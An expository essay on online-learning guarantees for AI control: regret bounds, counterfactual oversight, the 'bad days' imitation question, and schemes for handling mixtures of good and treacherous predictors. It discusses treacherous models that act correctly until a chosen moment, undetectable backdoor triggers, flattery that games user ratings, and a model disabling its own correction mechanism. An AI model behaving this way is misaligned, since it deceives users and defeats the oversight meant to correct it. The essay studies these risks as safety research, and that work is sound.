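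Montasser dropped the realizability assumption in November 2026. His learner uses brackets, each a pair of rules, one strict and one lenient, with some target rule always between them. If the strict rule accepts an input, so does the target, and if the lenient rule rejects it, so does the target. When the two rules differ, the bracket abstains. A bracket around the best rule in the class therefore never makes a mistake that the best rule would not make. The learner builds many brackets from the inputs it has seen, including any that the adversary inserted, and over time gives more weight to the brackets that err least.

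The method covers linear classifiers and neural networks whose units switch fully on or off, against adversaries that react to the learner. Without realizability, the number of abstentions on ordinary inputs and the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in the class can both grow as *T* to the power 2/3 over *T* rounds, or about 10,000 in a million rounds. With realizability, both can grow as √*T*, or about 1,000. These figures leave out logarithmic factors and the size of the class.

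A learner that does not know the distribution cannot do much better in general. For some classes of VC dimension 1, any such learner must make on the order of √*T* mistakes or √*T* unnecessary abstentions, even when the class contains a correct rule. To keep its mistakes below a fixed number, the learner would therefore have to ask more questions as *T* grows, whereas a KWIK learner asks a bounded number of questions however large *T* gets.

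The feedback also differs from KWIK's. Montasser's learner receives the correct label after every round, whether or not it answered. He also analyses a variant in which the learner receives the label only when it answered. A system that refers its doubtful cases to a person instead receives labels only for those cases.

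## Christiano's use of online guarantees to describe a capable predictor

Anyone can check the steps of KWIK learners and Bayesian mixtures, but Christiano wanted to reason about powerful predictors that nobody had built yet and that might be opaque. He therefore described them only by how well they predict. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, on Arbital, he looked for conditional claims that, given an AI that does one thing well, such as prediction, people could build an AI that does something else well. Someone who had the predictor could test such a claim by trying to build the second AI. Until then, people who wanted to prove the claim would first have to define "predicts well."

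Christiano supposed that most people thinking about AI safety had an informal picture of a good predictor. He considered his own model crude but more useful, and admitted that his background might bias him towards it.

### Online guarantees and the size of the regret

Christiano preferred online guarantees to batch guarantees, which stop holding once the data change. For example, if a company trains a predictor on its e-mail up to June and then merges with another firm, only an online guarantee still holds, as long as the predictor keeps getting feedback. He thought online guarantees were almost as easy to achieve as batch ones.

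The comparison class can also capture learning from few labels. A classifier might receive billions of images but the correct labels for only a few thousand. A person in that position would also use the unlabeled images, so a classifier guaranteed to match human strategies must use them too.

Many problems fall between prediction and the search for one good button in a thousand. Regret is logarithmic in the size of the class for prediction, because the learner can score every strategy afterwards, and linear for the search. For example, a learner that picks one of ten answers and sees only that answer's score still learns something about every strategy that would have picked the same answer. The Exp4 algorithm uses this to achieve regret of order √(*KT* log *N*), with *K* answers, *N* strategies and *T* rounds. For ten answers, a million strategies and a million rounds, this is about 12,000,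 or 1.2 per cent of the rounds. Christiano mentioned Exp4 in 2018 and added that demonstrations can reduce the regret further, because a learner that sees an expert's choice does not have to find a good answer by chance.

### How a good total can hide bad predictions

Christiano objected to his own model mainly because a predictor can make up for terrible answers to important questions by doing better than humans on trivial ones. This effect can be large under log loss.

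Suppose there are a million trivial details, each with two possible outcomes, and a human forecaster can do no better than 50 per cent on them, losing one bit on each. If the predictor can tell which outcome is slightly more likely, and that outcome occurs 56 per cent of the time, it loses about 0.99 bits per detail on average. Over a million predictions, the gain of about 0.01 bits per detail adds up to about 10,000 bits.

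If the predictor gives the correct answer to an important question a probability of one in a million, its log loss on that question is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. If the human would have been nearly certain of the correct answer, the predictor loses about 20 bits of its 10,000-bit lead. After 500 such errors, its total log loss is about the same as the human's, so it has no regret even though it got 500 important predictions badly wrong.

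A less extreme predictor could also mislead people. If they act on whichever of two answers it rates as more probable, it only has to give the true answer a probability of 49 per cent. Each such prediction adds about 1.03 bits of log loss, so a limit of 10,000 bits would allow some 9,700 wrong decisions. A similar problem arises in Christiano's question about imitating a human with few bad days, because a limit on total log loss does not determine which answers are bad.

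The difficulty also arises with predictors that are not adversarial. Angelopoulos, Jordan and Tibshirani (2025) note that it is not always clear how regret relates to the goals of learning. People may also care about a forecaster's bias, or how often its stated ranges contain the true value, and its loss relative to a fixed reference may not determine either.

### Comparing a predictor with modified versions of itself

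Christiano thought such a predictor was doing something "really dumb", because a human working with it could easily do better. The human would use its predictions about trivial details and rely on ordinary judgment for the important questions. In the example, this team keeps the 10,000-bit gain and avoids the 10,000-bit loss, so the predictor's regret relative to the team is 10,000 bits.

He therefore proposed a comparison class that contains every simple modification of the predictor itself. One version contains all strategies that a human could carry out while consulting the predictor, and another contains all linear predictors that use its output as an extra input. A predictor with only 20 bits of regret relative to the first class could not ruin 500 important predictions in exchange for trivial ones.

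The team uses the predictor's own answers to trivial questions, so the predictor can't outperform the team on them. But it can still outperform the human on some important questions, and those gains can offset a terrible answer to another. To prevent this, the team must also know which important questions to leave to the predictor.

Christiano called the approach "unsatisfying" but gave no reason. One possible reason is that it is circular. The standard changes with the predictor, so it is not obvious that any predictor can meet it. For example, if a forecaster must answer yes or no, an adversary can make every answer wrong. The modification "reverse every answer" would then always be right, and the forecaster's regret would grow by one in every round. A forecaster that can state probabilities can avoid this by saying 50 per cent, which reversal leaves unchanged.

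### Bias-detecting online learners

*Online Learning 1*, a 2016 post describing an idea of Jessica Taylor's, generalises this solution. Each expert is a rule for changing the learner's prediction, rather than a source of separate predictions, and represents a hypothesis about how the learner's prediction is biased. The learner has access to all the rules and weights each by its estimated reliability. It then searches for a fixed point, a prediction that the weighted average of the rules would leave unchanged.

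Suppose the learner is forecasting rain. Rule A moves any forecast halfway towards 100 per cent, and rule B moves it halfway towards zero. If the learner gives A a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3, the fixed point is 70 per cent, because A would change this to 85 per cent and B to 35 per cent, and their weighted average is 70 per cent. If it rains, A's forecast is more accurate than B's, so A gains weight and the next forecast is higher.

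In symbols, the learner chooses a prediction *p* for which

*p* = Σ *w*ᵢ · *E*ᵢ(*p*),

where *E*ᵢ is the *i*-th rule and *w*ᵢ its weight. At least one such *p* exists by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, provided that the rules are continuous and the possible predictions form a bounded set that includes its edges and has no gaps or dents.

The right-hand side is what an ordinary expert algorithm would predict if the experts had recommended *E*₁(*p*), *E*₂(*p*) and so on. By the usual regret bound, the learner's total loss therefore exceeds that of any one expert by at most order √(*T* log *N*). Each expert's recommendation is the learner's own prediction after one of the modifications, so no modification on the list would have improved the total by more than that. The proof requires a convex loss with bounded slope.

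So the post proves a version of Christiano's repair for a finite list of known, continuous modifications, and the circularity is harmless in this setting. But with 1,000 modifications and a million rounds, the bound is again about 2,600, up to a constant factor. If each ruined prediction adds one unit of loss, this is too weak to rule out the 500 ruined predictions. At the same rate of failure, the bound would start to rule them out only after about 28 million rounds.

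The theorem does not cover log loss, because the slope of log loss is unbounded near probability zero, but the mixture bound gives a much better result for it. If the learner updates its weights as a Bayesian mixture does and predicts the fixed point each time, its prediction equals the mixture's in every round. With 1,000 equally weighted modifications, its total log loss is at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, more than any one of them would have incurred. A single 20-bit failure is possible only if the learner has outperformed the human by at least 10 bits on other important questions.

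To include Christiano's human team, one of the rules would have to be "use the human's answer if the question is important, and otherwise change nothing". The proof still works if a rule varies from round to round like this, but the learner needs the human's answer before it predicts. It would therefore have to consult a person on every important question, which removes much of the reason for having a predictor.

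The result also concerns a learner built in this particular way. Christiano's repair was an assumption about a powerful predictor of unknown design, and the theorem is no reason to think a neural network trained in the usual way would satisfy that assumption.

### Computing the fixed point

A commenter on *Online Learning 1* pointed out that finding even an approximate fixed point is PPAD-hard in general, which means that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for it. The commenter suggested that a learner could instead choose at random from a set of candidates that the rules leave unchanged on average.

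Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2024) proved in *Efficient Φ-Regret Minimization with Low-Degree Swap Deviations in Extensive-Form Games* that a similar shortcut works for players in a game. The player starts with any strategy, applies the modification repeatedly for *L* steps, and then plays one of the *L* strategies at random. Each strategy is the modified version of the one before, so the changes add up to the difference between the last result and the starting point, and the average change is of order 1/*L*. If the modification is "reverse every answer", the sequence is yes, no, yes, no, and a random choice from it is as good as a coin flip.

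Getting one more decimal place of accuracy this way takes ten times as many steps. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (2025) gives a method whose running time is polynomial in the number of decimal places and the dimension. These results use payoffs that are linear in the player's strategy. Log loss is not linear, so a forecaster whose predictions stay unchanged on average could still have a higher total loss than the modified version.

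Another commenter noted that Blum and Mansour had used the same underlying idea before Taylor, in 2007, for linear modifications, whose fixed points are easy to compute. They illustrate a modification with the advice "every time you bought IBM, you should have bought Microsoft instead". A learner has low swap regret if no such rule for replacing its actions would have helped it much.

*From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, by Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, showed that wherever an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret, another can achieve low swap regret, even with infinitely many actions. But this approach can take many rounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, the number grows roughly as *N* to the power 1/ε in a game of size *N*, where ε is the average regret the player will accept.

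### When the feedback depends on the action

The guarantees described so far concern predictions that do not affect the outcome. Christiano also considered an agent that receives an input, takes an action and is then given a payoff function, which assigns a score to every action it could have taken. A user might provide these scores, but the agent's action may already have affected them by changing the world or the user's opinions.

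Suppose an assistant can send a user either a plain report or a flattering one. After receiving the plain report, the user would rate it 0.7 and the flattering one 0.4. After receiving the flattering report, the same user would rate it 0.9 and the plain one 0.5.

Christiano distinguished two guarantees for such a case. The first compares strategies while holding the sequence of payoff functions fixed. An assistant that always sends the plain report has no regret, because flattery would have earned only 0.4 under those payoff functions. An assistant that always flatters has no regret either. The second guarantee accounts for how the ratings would have changed if the assistant had acted differently. The plain assistant now has a regret of 0.2 per round, because flattery would have earned 0.9, and it can avoid regret only by flattering.

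Christiano thought the first guarantee was usually easier to achieve and seemed more useful for AI control. The example suggests that it is more useful because it does not reward an agent for changing its user's judgment, although it doesn't prevent the agent from doing so. It is easier to achieve because the payoff function scores every alternative at once, whereas under the second guarantee the agent must try an action to see what ratings follow it.

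### Questions whose answers nobody knows

Christiano noted that many proposals for AI control need a system that can answer questions people cannot yet answer. An obvious way to get one is to train a predictor on questions with known answers and then ask it the others. He found it plausible that this would work, but did not think anyone could state a property of the predictor that would guarantee success without "unappealing" assumptions.

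Many models fit the training data. One gives the correct answer to every question, and another gives the answer that the person who wrote the training data would give. The two agree wherever that person is right, so low regret on the training questions does not favour one over the other. Christiano warned that even Solomonoff induction, an idealised mixture over all computable hypotheses, might learn the second model.

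This is a case of inductive ambiguity that a KWIK learner cannot resolve by asking. If the two models disagree on a new question and the learner asks the same person, the label will match the second model, and the elimination algorithm will discard the correct model. Christiano also argued that if people can never produce data that separates the right answer from their own, they cannot test whether the system gives the right answer, and that if they can test it, they can also use the test for training.

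Christiano saw a similarity to learning from a few labels and many unlabeled examples, where data from one task can help with another. But he insisted that reducing the amount of feedback a system needs is quite different from eliminating it.

### The 2018 exchange on regret bounds

In July 2018, a summary of Christiano's research agenda, posted on the forum LessWrong, led to a long discussion of how online guarantees could help it. By then he planned to train a model on small subtasks and solve larger tasks by combining many calls to it. One larger task was to test a second model by searching for inputs that would make it behave badly.

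A critic in the discussion asked how a regret bound could help with this. If the model's regret so far is 1,000 below the limit, the bound would still allow the next 1,000 answers to be wrong. The critic had first hoped that training could use up the regret, leaving little for later. Christiano called that "extremely infeasible", because it would require knowing the exact bound and finding every mistake the model could make.

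Christiano accepted the point about the 1,000 wrong answers, but replied that running the model 1,001 times would guarantee a good one and would probably still be a tiny part of the total training. If the model searching for bad inputs fails in 10 per cent of its searches, those searches are wasted, but this doesn't mean that the model under test fails on 10 per cent of its inputs. A single successful search is enough to expose a bad input. He hoped this would turn a guarantee about average performance into one about the worst case.

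The reply works for searches because a failed search does no harm and can be repeated. It also requires the comparison class to contain a model that is good at searching, which Christiano said he would have to argue for separately. The critic pointed out that a deployed model's remaining regret might "come due" at any time, and human feedback could then be far too slow. Christiano agreed, and said this was true of any machine-learning system. He thought it more likely than not that, if his plan worked at all, the human's part could shrink to answering small questions or disappear.

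The critic also worried that the model might need exponentially many examples to learn. Christiano expected that people could check this by experiment, without a provable bound, because no adversary would be working against them at that point. This surprised the critic, who had taken the talk of guarantees to mean that the plan depended on proofs.

Christiano's confidence rested partly on how neural networks behave in practice. They are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the network. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument, in the same discussion, that this method would produce functions with "weird squiggles", unusual inputs that look ordinary but make the network fail. Christiano answered that if the inputs change, people can retrain the network on the new ones. He thought all the evidence so far was consistent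 with gradient descent "de facto obtaining an online regret bound".

No theorem establishes this for neural networks in general. The standard proof requires a convex loss (roughly, one with a single valley), and the loss of a neural network is not convex. Christiano later acknowledged this and offered an informal argument for a weaker bound, relative to the best model that training can find.

Even a network that satisfied such a bound could have squiggles. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. After a million examples, it made no errors on 10 million test points, but most axes of its learned boundary were in the wrong place, so it would misclassify some points on the spheres. The 2024 essay also reports more encouraging results. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers to resist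 small alterations and found that the alterations that still fooled them also changed human judgments.

Christiano thought the harder problem was that retraining works only if people can still retrain the model after it fails. A model might fail by dismantling the mechanism that was supposed to correct it.

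## Christiano's question about imitating a human with few failures

Christiano's question on Arbital is the most exactly stated problem in the three agendas. It concerns a system that answers 100,000 questions a day and learns from one human answer a day. He asked how low a limit anyone could guarantee on the number of bad days, meaning days with any unacceptable answer, even if the predictor's errors are adversarial.

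The question came from a method of supervision that Christiano called counterfactual oversight. In the version in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system that needs a human judgment flips a biased coin that comes up heads, say, once in 100,000 flips. This is the same ratio of human answers to decisions as in the question. On heads, the system consults a human, who can take hours to reply. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say. One person could then oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by reviewing a few decisions a day.

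Christiano saw two dangers in prediction errors. The system might keep making bad predictions in situations the human rarely reviews, so nobody corrects them, or a few bad predictions might be enough to cause a catastrophe. He considered the first more fundamental and put off the second, which is why the question simply counts bad days. He also wrote in Arbital's *Efficient feedback* that the shortage of human feedback was holding back practical AI control projects at the time.

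### Limits on the number of bad days

Let *N* be the number of questions a day. The predictor's total log loss on its training examples is at most *R* = 10 bits above that of a good-enough predictor. Nobody needs to have built the good-enough predictor. Christiano also assumes that all of a predictor's answers on a given day are acceptable if its expected log loss over that day's questions is less than one bit above the good-enough predictor's.

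The simplest strategy is to pick the human's question at random. On a bad day, the predictor's expected loss over all *N* questions is at least one bit too high, so the excess on a random question is at least 1/*N* of a bit on average. The total excess is limited to *R* bits, so the expected number of bad days is at most *N* × *R* = 1,000,000, or about 2,700 years' worth. This proof holds as long as the predictor cannot offset the excess by outperforming the good-enough predictor on other questions.

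The limit on bad days is much lower if the predictor is an explicit list of weighted hypotheses, with at least 1/1000 of the weight on hypotheses as good as the good-enough predictor. Each day, the system asks the human the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. Christiano said that standard techniques then give at most 1,000 bad days. The proof is short if every hypothesis gives one definite answer to each question and the good hypotheses always match the human.

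Suppose the system always gives the answer with the most weight behind it. On a bad day, the good hypotheses disagreed with that answer on some question, so at least 1/1000 of the original weight was behind other answers. The most disputed question has at least as much weight outside its leading answer. Whatever the human says about it, hypotheses with at least 1/1000 of the original weight turn out to be wrong, and the system discards them. The good hypotheses always survive, so after 999 bad days only they are left, however many questions there are each day.

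Christiano didn't think any strategy could do better than min(2ᴿ, *N*) in the worst case, which is about 1,000 here. His example has many equally probable models, each of which gives a strange answer to one question of its own and the ordinary answer to everything else. Suppose there are 1,024 models and one is correct. A mixture of them loses at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits more than the correct one, as Christiano's question requires. But the mixture gives the ordinary answer to every question, including the one where the strange answer is right. If the same questions come up every day, every day is bad until the human happens to get that question. Each human answer tests only one model, so the search can take about 1,000 days, or half that on average. With fewer than 1,024 questions a day, going through them in turn is enough, which is why the formula includes *N*.

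The example is convincing for a plain mixture, but Christiano stated the general limit only as his opinion and allowed solvers to make extra assumptions that might rule the example out.

Christiano wanted a strategy that achieves 2ᴿ, or any other limit that does not depend on *N*, without access to the hypotheses. Nobody had proved that such a strategy exists. Even a limit of 2ᴿ would be useful only for small *R*. When *R* is 30 bits, 2ᴿ is about a billion, while random checking guarantees a limit of three million.

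### Why opacity matters

A neural network outputs probabilities, but nobody can extract a list of weighted hypotheses from it. Without that list, there is no obvious way to find the question on which the hypotheses disagree most.

Asking the human the question on which the network is least certain doesn't work, because the network's output doesn't show whether an answer would help it learn. Suppose it gives two answers a probability of 50 per cent each, both when the human is asked to pick heads or tails and when the human is asked whether a dose of medicine is safe. The human has no settled answer to the first question, so more examples will not help. On the second, the network might be giving equal weight to a good model of the human and a bad one, and a single human answer would decide between them.

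Seeing the human's answer does not show whether the network predicted well, either. If the network gave that answer a probability of 1 per cent, it may have made a bad prediction, or the human may have been equally likely to give any of a hundred answers. Telling which is the case would require comparing the network's loss with the good-enough predictor's loss, and nobody has the good-enough predictor. Christiano knew of several standard criteria for choosing questions in active learning, but none seemed to work in the worst case.

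He considered using the predictor to find its own weak points by having it name a question it will answer badly. If it does answer that question badly, training on the human's answer makes rapid progress. If it answers that question well but would have answered another badly, it has mispredicted its own performance. Correcting that error is also progress, but possibly exponentially slower, which is where the 2ᴿ comes from. A predictor within 10 bits of the good-enough one gives any outcome at least 1/1024 of the probability that the good-enough one gives it, so it might name the right question only once in about a thousand tries. The plan still needs a way to tell whether the predictor answered a question badly, which brings back the problem of the unknown gap.

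Christiano required a solution to work even when the errors are adversarial, but he was generous about almost everything else. Solvers could assume that the good-enough predictor knows which questions the system will get wrong. They could train on questions from some other source, or ask the predictor what will happen today given what happens tomorrow. They could even assume that the predictor is a Solomonoff inductor with an extra device that lets it predict environments containing machines like itself. Nobody could build such a predictor, but a solution for it would at least show that no realistic impossibility proof exists.

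### Where adversarial errors could come from

A good predictor has to account for the possibility that its data come from a simulation run by someone with goals of their own, rather than from a world in which everything is as it appears. Whoever runs the simulation could make it match the real world for years and then depart from it on one question, chosen because a wrong answer there would benefit them.

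Christiano called this kind of error exotic but still thought worst-case guarantees were worth having. A guarantee that covers a deliberate adversary also covers accidental errors that happen to fall in the worst places. If the error affects one of the day's 100,000 questions, random checking has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching it that day. An active learner would try to find it before the wrong answer did any damage.

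### The tree-structured version

Christiano was especially interested in a harder version, with one question for every string of up to 100 bits. In his example, a human wants to know how many 100-bit primes there are. To find out how many start with the bits 10, the human asks the system how many start with 100 and how many start with 101, and adds the two answers. The system answers each question by predicting what a human would say after asking two further questions, and so on.

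Suppose the predictor would give an absurdly large count of the primes starting with 100100. If it can also predict this error, its answer for 10010 will be too large as well, because it predicts that the human will add in the absurd count. The error passes up the tree until the total for all 100-bit primes is wrong.

The tree has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ questions. The system uses hardly any of them on a given day, but a question that nobody asks can still make the day go wrong, because answers further up the tree depend on the answer the predictor would give to it. The random-checking limit of *N* × *R* is therefore useless here, while a limit of 2ᴿ would still be 1,024 bad days.

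The tree-structured version of the problem matters for Christiano's plan to build strong systems from weaker ones. In that plan, a human answers a hard question by splitting it up and passing the parts to the current system, and the next system learns to predict what the human says with this help. One bad prediction deep in the tree could spoil the answer at the top. Christiano thought that if this version turned out to be impossible to solve, it would be "a real challenge to this bootstrapping scheme". It also seemed to him much harder to solve, and even to state well, than the original.

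### Taylor's scheme for good and bad predictors

Jessica Taylor noticed that active learning could itself be dangerous. Her post *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* reduces the problem to *n* predictors, where one is good but nobody knows which, and the rest may be "arbitrarily evil". If the system looks for questions on which the predictors disagree and asks the human those questions, a bad predictor can control what the human reads. It can do this by agreeing with the others on everything except one weird question, which might be worded to manipulate the human.

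In Taylor's scheme, the system no longer searches for questions.

1. A question arrives in the ordinary course of work.
2. The system compares the answers of the predictors that have scored well so far.
3. If they roughly agree, it gives the answer they agree on.
4. If they differ significantly, it asks the human, passes on the human's answer, and scores each predictor on how well it predicted that answer.

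A bad predictor can still cause a consultation by disagreeing, but only about a question that would have come up anyway. Such a question is unlikely to do harm when a human reads it.

Taylor hoped to prove that the number of consultations would be not much more than linear in *n*, and noted that her setting was close to KWIK learning. If every predictor gives one definite answer and the good one always matches the human, the KWIK elimination argument gives at most *n* − 1 consultations. But human answers vary, and the KWIK bound for noisy yes-or-no answers is far larger. With 1,024 predictors, a tolerance of 0.05 and 99 per cent confidence, it is about 5 million, up to a constant factor. Taylor said she was working on an algorithm better suited to this application.

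The scheme avoids bad answers but causes delays. As long as the good predictor scores well, the system never gives an answer that differs much from that predictor's. But Christiano's human can answer only one question a day, so if the predictors disagree about fifty of the day's questions, forty-nine must wait. The scheme also assumes that somebody can run the *n* predictors separately, so it does not address opacity.

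Some decisions can't wait for a human to deliberate. A crane holding a load over a street can't pause for hours, and a bad predictor could disagree at just that moment. Taylor's partial solution was to forecast which questions are likely to come up and ask the human in advance about one on which the predictors disagree. This brings back a search for disputed questions, so she wanted a weak search that considers only a modest number of candidates and never examines the predictors' internals. The question it finds carries little information about those internals, which makes it hard for a bad predictor to get a carefully optimised question put to the human.

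### Acting only where the leading models agree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves theorems about a learner that works on a similar principle. The learner imitates a human demonstrator in an environment that never restarts, so a mistake can change everything that follows. It starts with a countable list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever the demonstrator acts.

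At each step, the imitator uses only the leading models. A model is leading if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models that are at least as heavy. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

Suppose there are two leading models. One gives a 70 per cent probability that the demonstrator goes left and 30 per cent that the demonstrator goes right, and the other gives 50 per cent for each. The learner takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, so it goes left with probability 50 per cent, goes right with 30 per cent, and asks with the remaining 20 per cent. If one model gives a 100 per cent probability that the demonstrator would switch off an alarm and the other gives 100 per cent that the demonstrator would leave it on, the lower probability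 is zero for both actions and the learner always asks. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the learner never takes an action by itself that the demonstrator would never take.

Let *w* be the true model's prior weight. The true model stays among the leading ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, so α has to be well below *w*. The learner also asks less and less often. If we cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over all time, the expected total is at most

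|*A*| · α⁻³ · (24/*w* + 12),

where |*A*| is the number of possible actions. With two actions, *w* = 1/1000 and α = 1/100,000, the true model stays in with a probability of at least 99 per cent, but the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁹. In the explicit version of Christiano's problem, the same prior weight gave 999 bad days. Cohen and colleagues called this dependence on α "unfortunate" and did not know whether it could be improved.

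In practice, the learner can do far better than the bound. In a simulation, it imitated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, considering about half a million models of her. Over 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which brought a request, it consulted her about 487 times on average, while the theorem's bound for these settings is around 10⁵⁰. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

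Another theorem shows that if a bad event would be very unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, it is also unlikely with the imitator, as long as the true model stays among the leading ones. But the upper bound on the event's probability with the imitator shrinks only with a power of the logarithm of its probability with the demonstrator, so the bound is useful only when the latter probability is extremely small.

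These results don't assume i.i.d. questions or honest models, but they require an explicit list that contains an exactly correct model of the human. Cohen and colleagues named this requirement as a main weakness. Choosing α also requires an estimate of *w*, and they had no general advice on how to get one.

### How many bad hypotheses there might be

Michael Cohen announced the theorems in the AI Alignment Forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021). Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that training does not select a model with aims of its own. Christiano replied with an example in which the learner has to ask very many questions.

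Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, one of them correct, and 1,000 decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all 999 wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, only one hypothesis predicts the wrong action. One hypothesis therefore disagrees with the rest every time, and it might be the correct one, so the learner has to ask on all 1,000 decisions. The number of questions grows in proportion to 1/*w*, not to its logarithm. For a weight of 1/1024, this is the 2ᴿ of Christiano's original question. Cohen agreed and said that his own bound was worse.

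Christiano guessed that the true model of a human would have a prior weight below 2 to the power −10¹⁴, which corresponds to more than 10¹⁴ bits rather than his original 10. Cohen thought this overstated the problem. Most wrong models make mistakes about ordinary things, so at first each observation should eliminate a large share of them. The remaining wrong models are treacherous ones, which predict correctly until a chosen moment. The size of the problem then depends on the ratio of their combined weight to the weight of the correct model.

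They disagreed about the size of this ratio. Christiano would not have been surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the correct one needed 100 more bits than a treacherous one. That alone would make the ratio about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰. Cohen guessed that the correct model would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that part of a program can need a longer description than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and run it.

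In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy showed that the ratio is nearly all that matters in a simple case where actions are yes-or-no and each hypothesis predicts one definite answer. Kosoy assumed that the correct hypothesis has weight at least δ and that all malign hypotheses together have weight at most ε. The system gives the answer with more weight if its lead exceeds ε, because the malign hypotheses alone could not have produced that lead. It also answers if the remaining hypotheses all agree, and otherwise it asks the human.

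At first, the learner asks only when the two sides are almost equal, so each human answer removes about half the remaining weight. After about log(1/ε) such answers, the remaining weight is down to around ε. Each later question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so there can be only about ε/δ of them. If ε is 1/1000 and δ is one in a million, the total is roughly 1,000 questions, compared with a million if the count were proportional to 1/δ.

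Christiano accepted that this settled the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and humans who always give the same answer. For humans whose answers vary, he expected a limit of around (ε/δ)². He listed three remaining problems.

- The ratio ε/δ might be 2¹⁰⁰ or more.
- Training a neural network is more like finding the single best hypothesis than like keeping many. Running enough hypotheses to check for agreement could multiply the cost of using the system by ε/δ.
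- Waiting for a human might not be safe if a whole population of trustworthy systems stopped at the same moment.

Kosoy replied to the last of these that people could start with one AI project and have it research how to organise the rest before handing trillions of robots to counterfactual oversight.

She also suggested training a population of networks from different starting points and checking how well they agree. Evan Hubinger, who had coined the term inner alignment, doubted that the networks would vary enough. He cited evidence that networks from the same training process behave very similarly, and more so as they get larger. If every network has the same flaw, their agreement proves little.

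Cohen and Hutter, however, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. They reply to six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner that pursues its own goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, also try to show that training will rarely produce a dangerous predictor. In their design, training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world, so training has no direct tendency to select dangerous predictors. They prove that the chance of getting one is small if dangerous predictors are rare to begin with. They expect them to be rare because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. This argument doesn't cover the case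 Christiano asked about, where one bad answer in 100,000 is enough to cause serious harm.

### Results for opaque models

Christiano's original question still appears to be open. Kosoy's argument and the theorems of Cohen and colleagues work with explicit hypotheses. No published result seems to give a limit independent of *N* for an opaque predictor, or to prove that no such limit exists.

The closest impossibility result is in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies a game in which an attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no and a distribution of inputs, and then one input is picked at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives the opposite answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a small fraction of inputs. The defender receives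 either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can nearly always win if that fraction is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The defender samples random inputs, labels them with the function it was given, and uses them to predict the function's answer on the input in question. The sample will probably contain none of the altered inputs, so the prediction will usually match the original function's answer. The defender repeats this with new samples and flags the input if most of the predictions differ from the given function's actual answer.

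Christiano and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defender can reliably win when the functions are those that polynomial-size circuits can compute, even with a complete description of the function. So having all of a network's weights is not, in general, as good as having a list of hypotheses. The result doesn't settle the 2016 question, because the defender in this game never gets a human's answer. The defender's one advantage is that the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, as the designer of a malign simulation could, hiding a backdoor would be too easy.

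*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes consensus sampling, a method that uses several models, some of which may be adversarial. It requires no access to the models' internals, only the ability to sample from each model and to calculate the probability each gives to any output. The following example uses three models, two of which are safe.

1. Pick a model at random and draw an output from it.
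2. Find the probability that each of the three models gives to this output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest figures divided by the average of all three.
4. If the output is rejected, start again, and abstain after a fixed number of rounds.

If all three models assign an output the same probability, the method always accepts it. If the adversarial model assigns it a probability of 90 per cent and the others assign it one in a million, the method accepts it about three times in a million. The chance of an unsafe output is at most the number of rounds times the average risk of the two safest models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe" and regardless of which models are safe.

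Kalai and colleagues tested this on images, with one of three sources hiding a fictitious credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would return a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37 per cent of the prompts with one round and on none with four. The adversarial source was deliberately simple, assigning a probability of 1 to its own picture.

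The method never consults a human, but a system could ask one whenever it abstains, as Taylor's scheme does when predictors disagree. It would have to ask very often when writing long texts, because two harmless language models may word the same reply differently, and their overlap can shrink exponentially with the length of the output. The bound on abstentions also requires a majority of safe models, whereas Taylor assumed only one good predictor among *n*. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), records how sampling fails and uses this record to exclude models that look unsafe for the task, but it too assumes that the safe models outnumber the unsafe ones.

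## Act-based agents and imitation of a human

Christiano thought systems that predict a human's judgment would be safer than ones with long-term goals of their own, so he wanted them to perform badly on only a few days. He gave his reasons in an Arbital essay that groups three kinds of system as "act-based agents", a term he credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

- An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of.
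- An imitation learner takes the action its user would tell it to take.
- A narrow value learner takes the action its user would prefer it to take.

When asked to book a trip, the approval-directed agent books the itinerary that the user would rate highest. The imitator books what the user would have told it to book. The narrow value learner infers that the user wants to arrive before noon and change trains only once, and books accordingly. All three act only on what the user wants done now, not on long-term goals such as the user's career.

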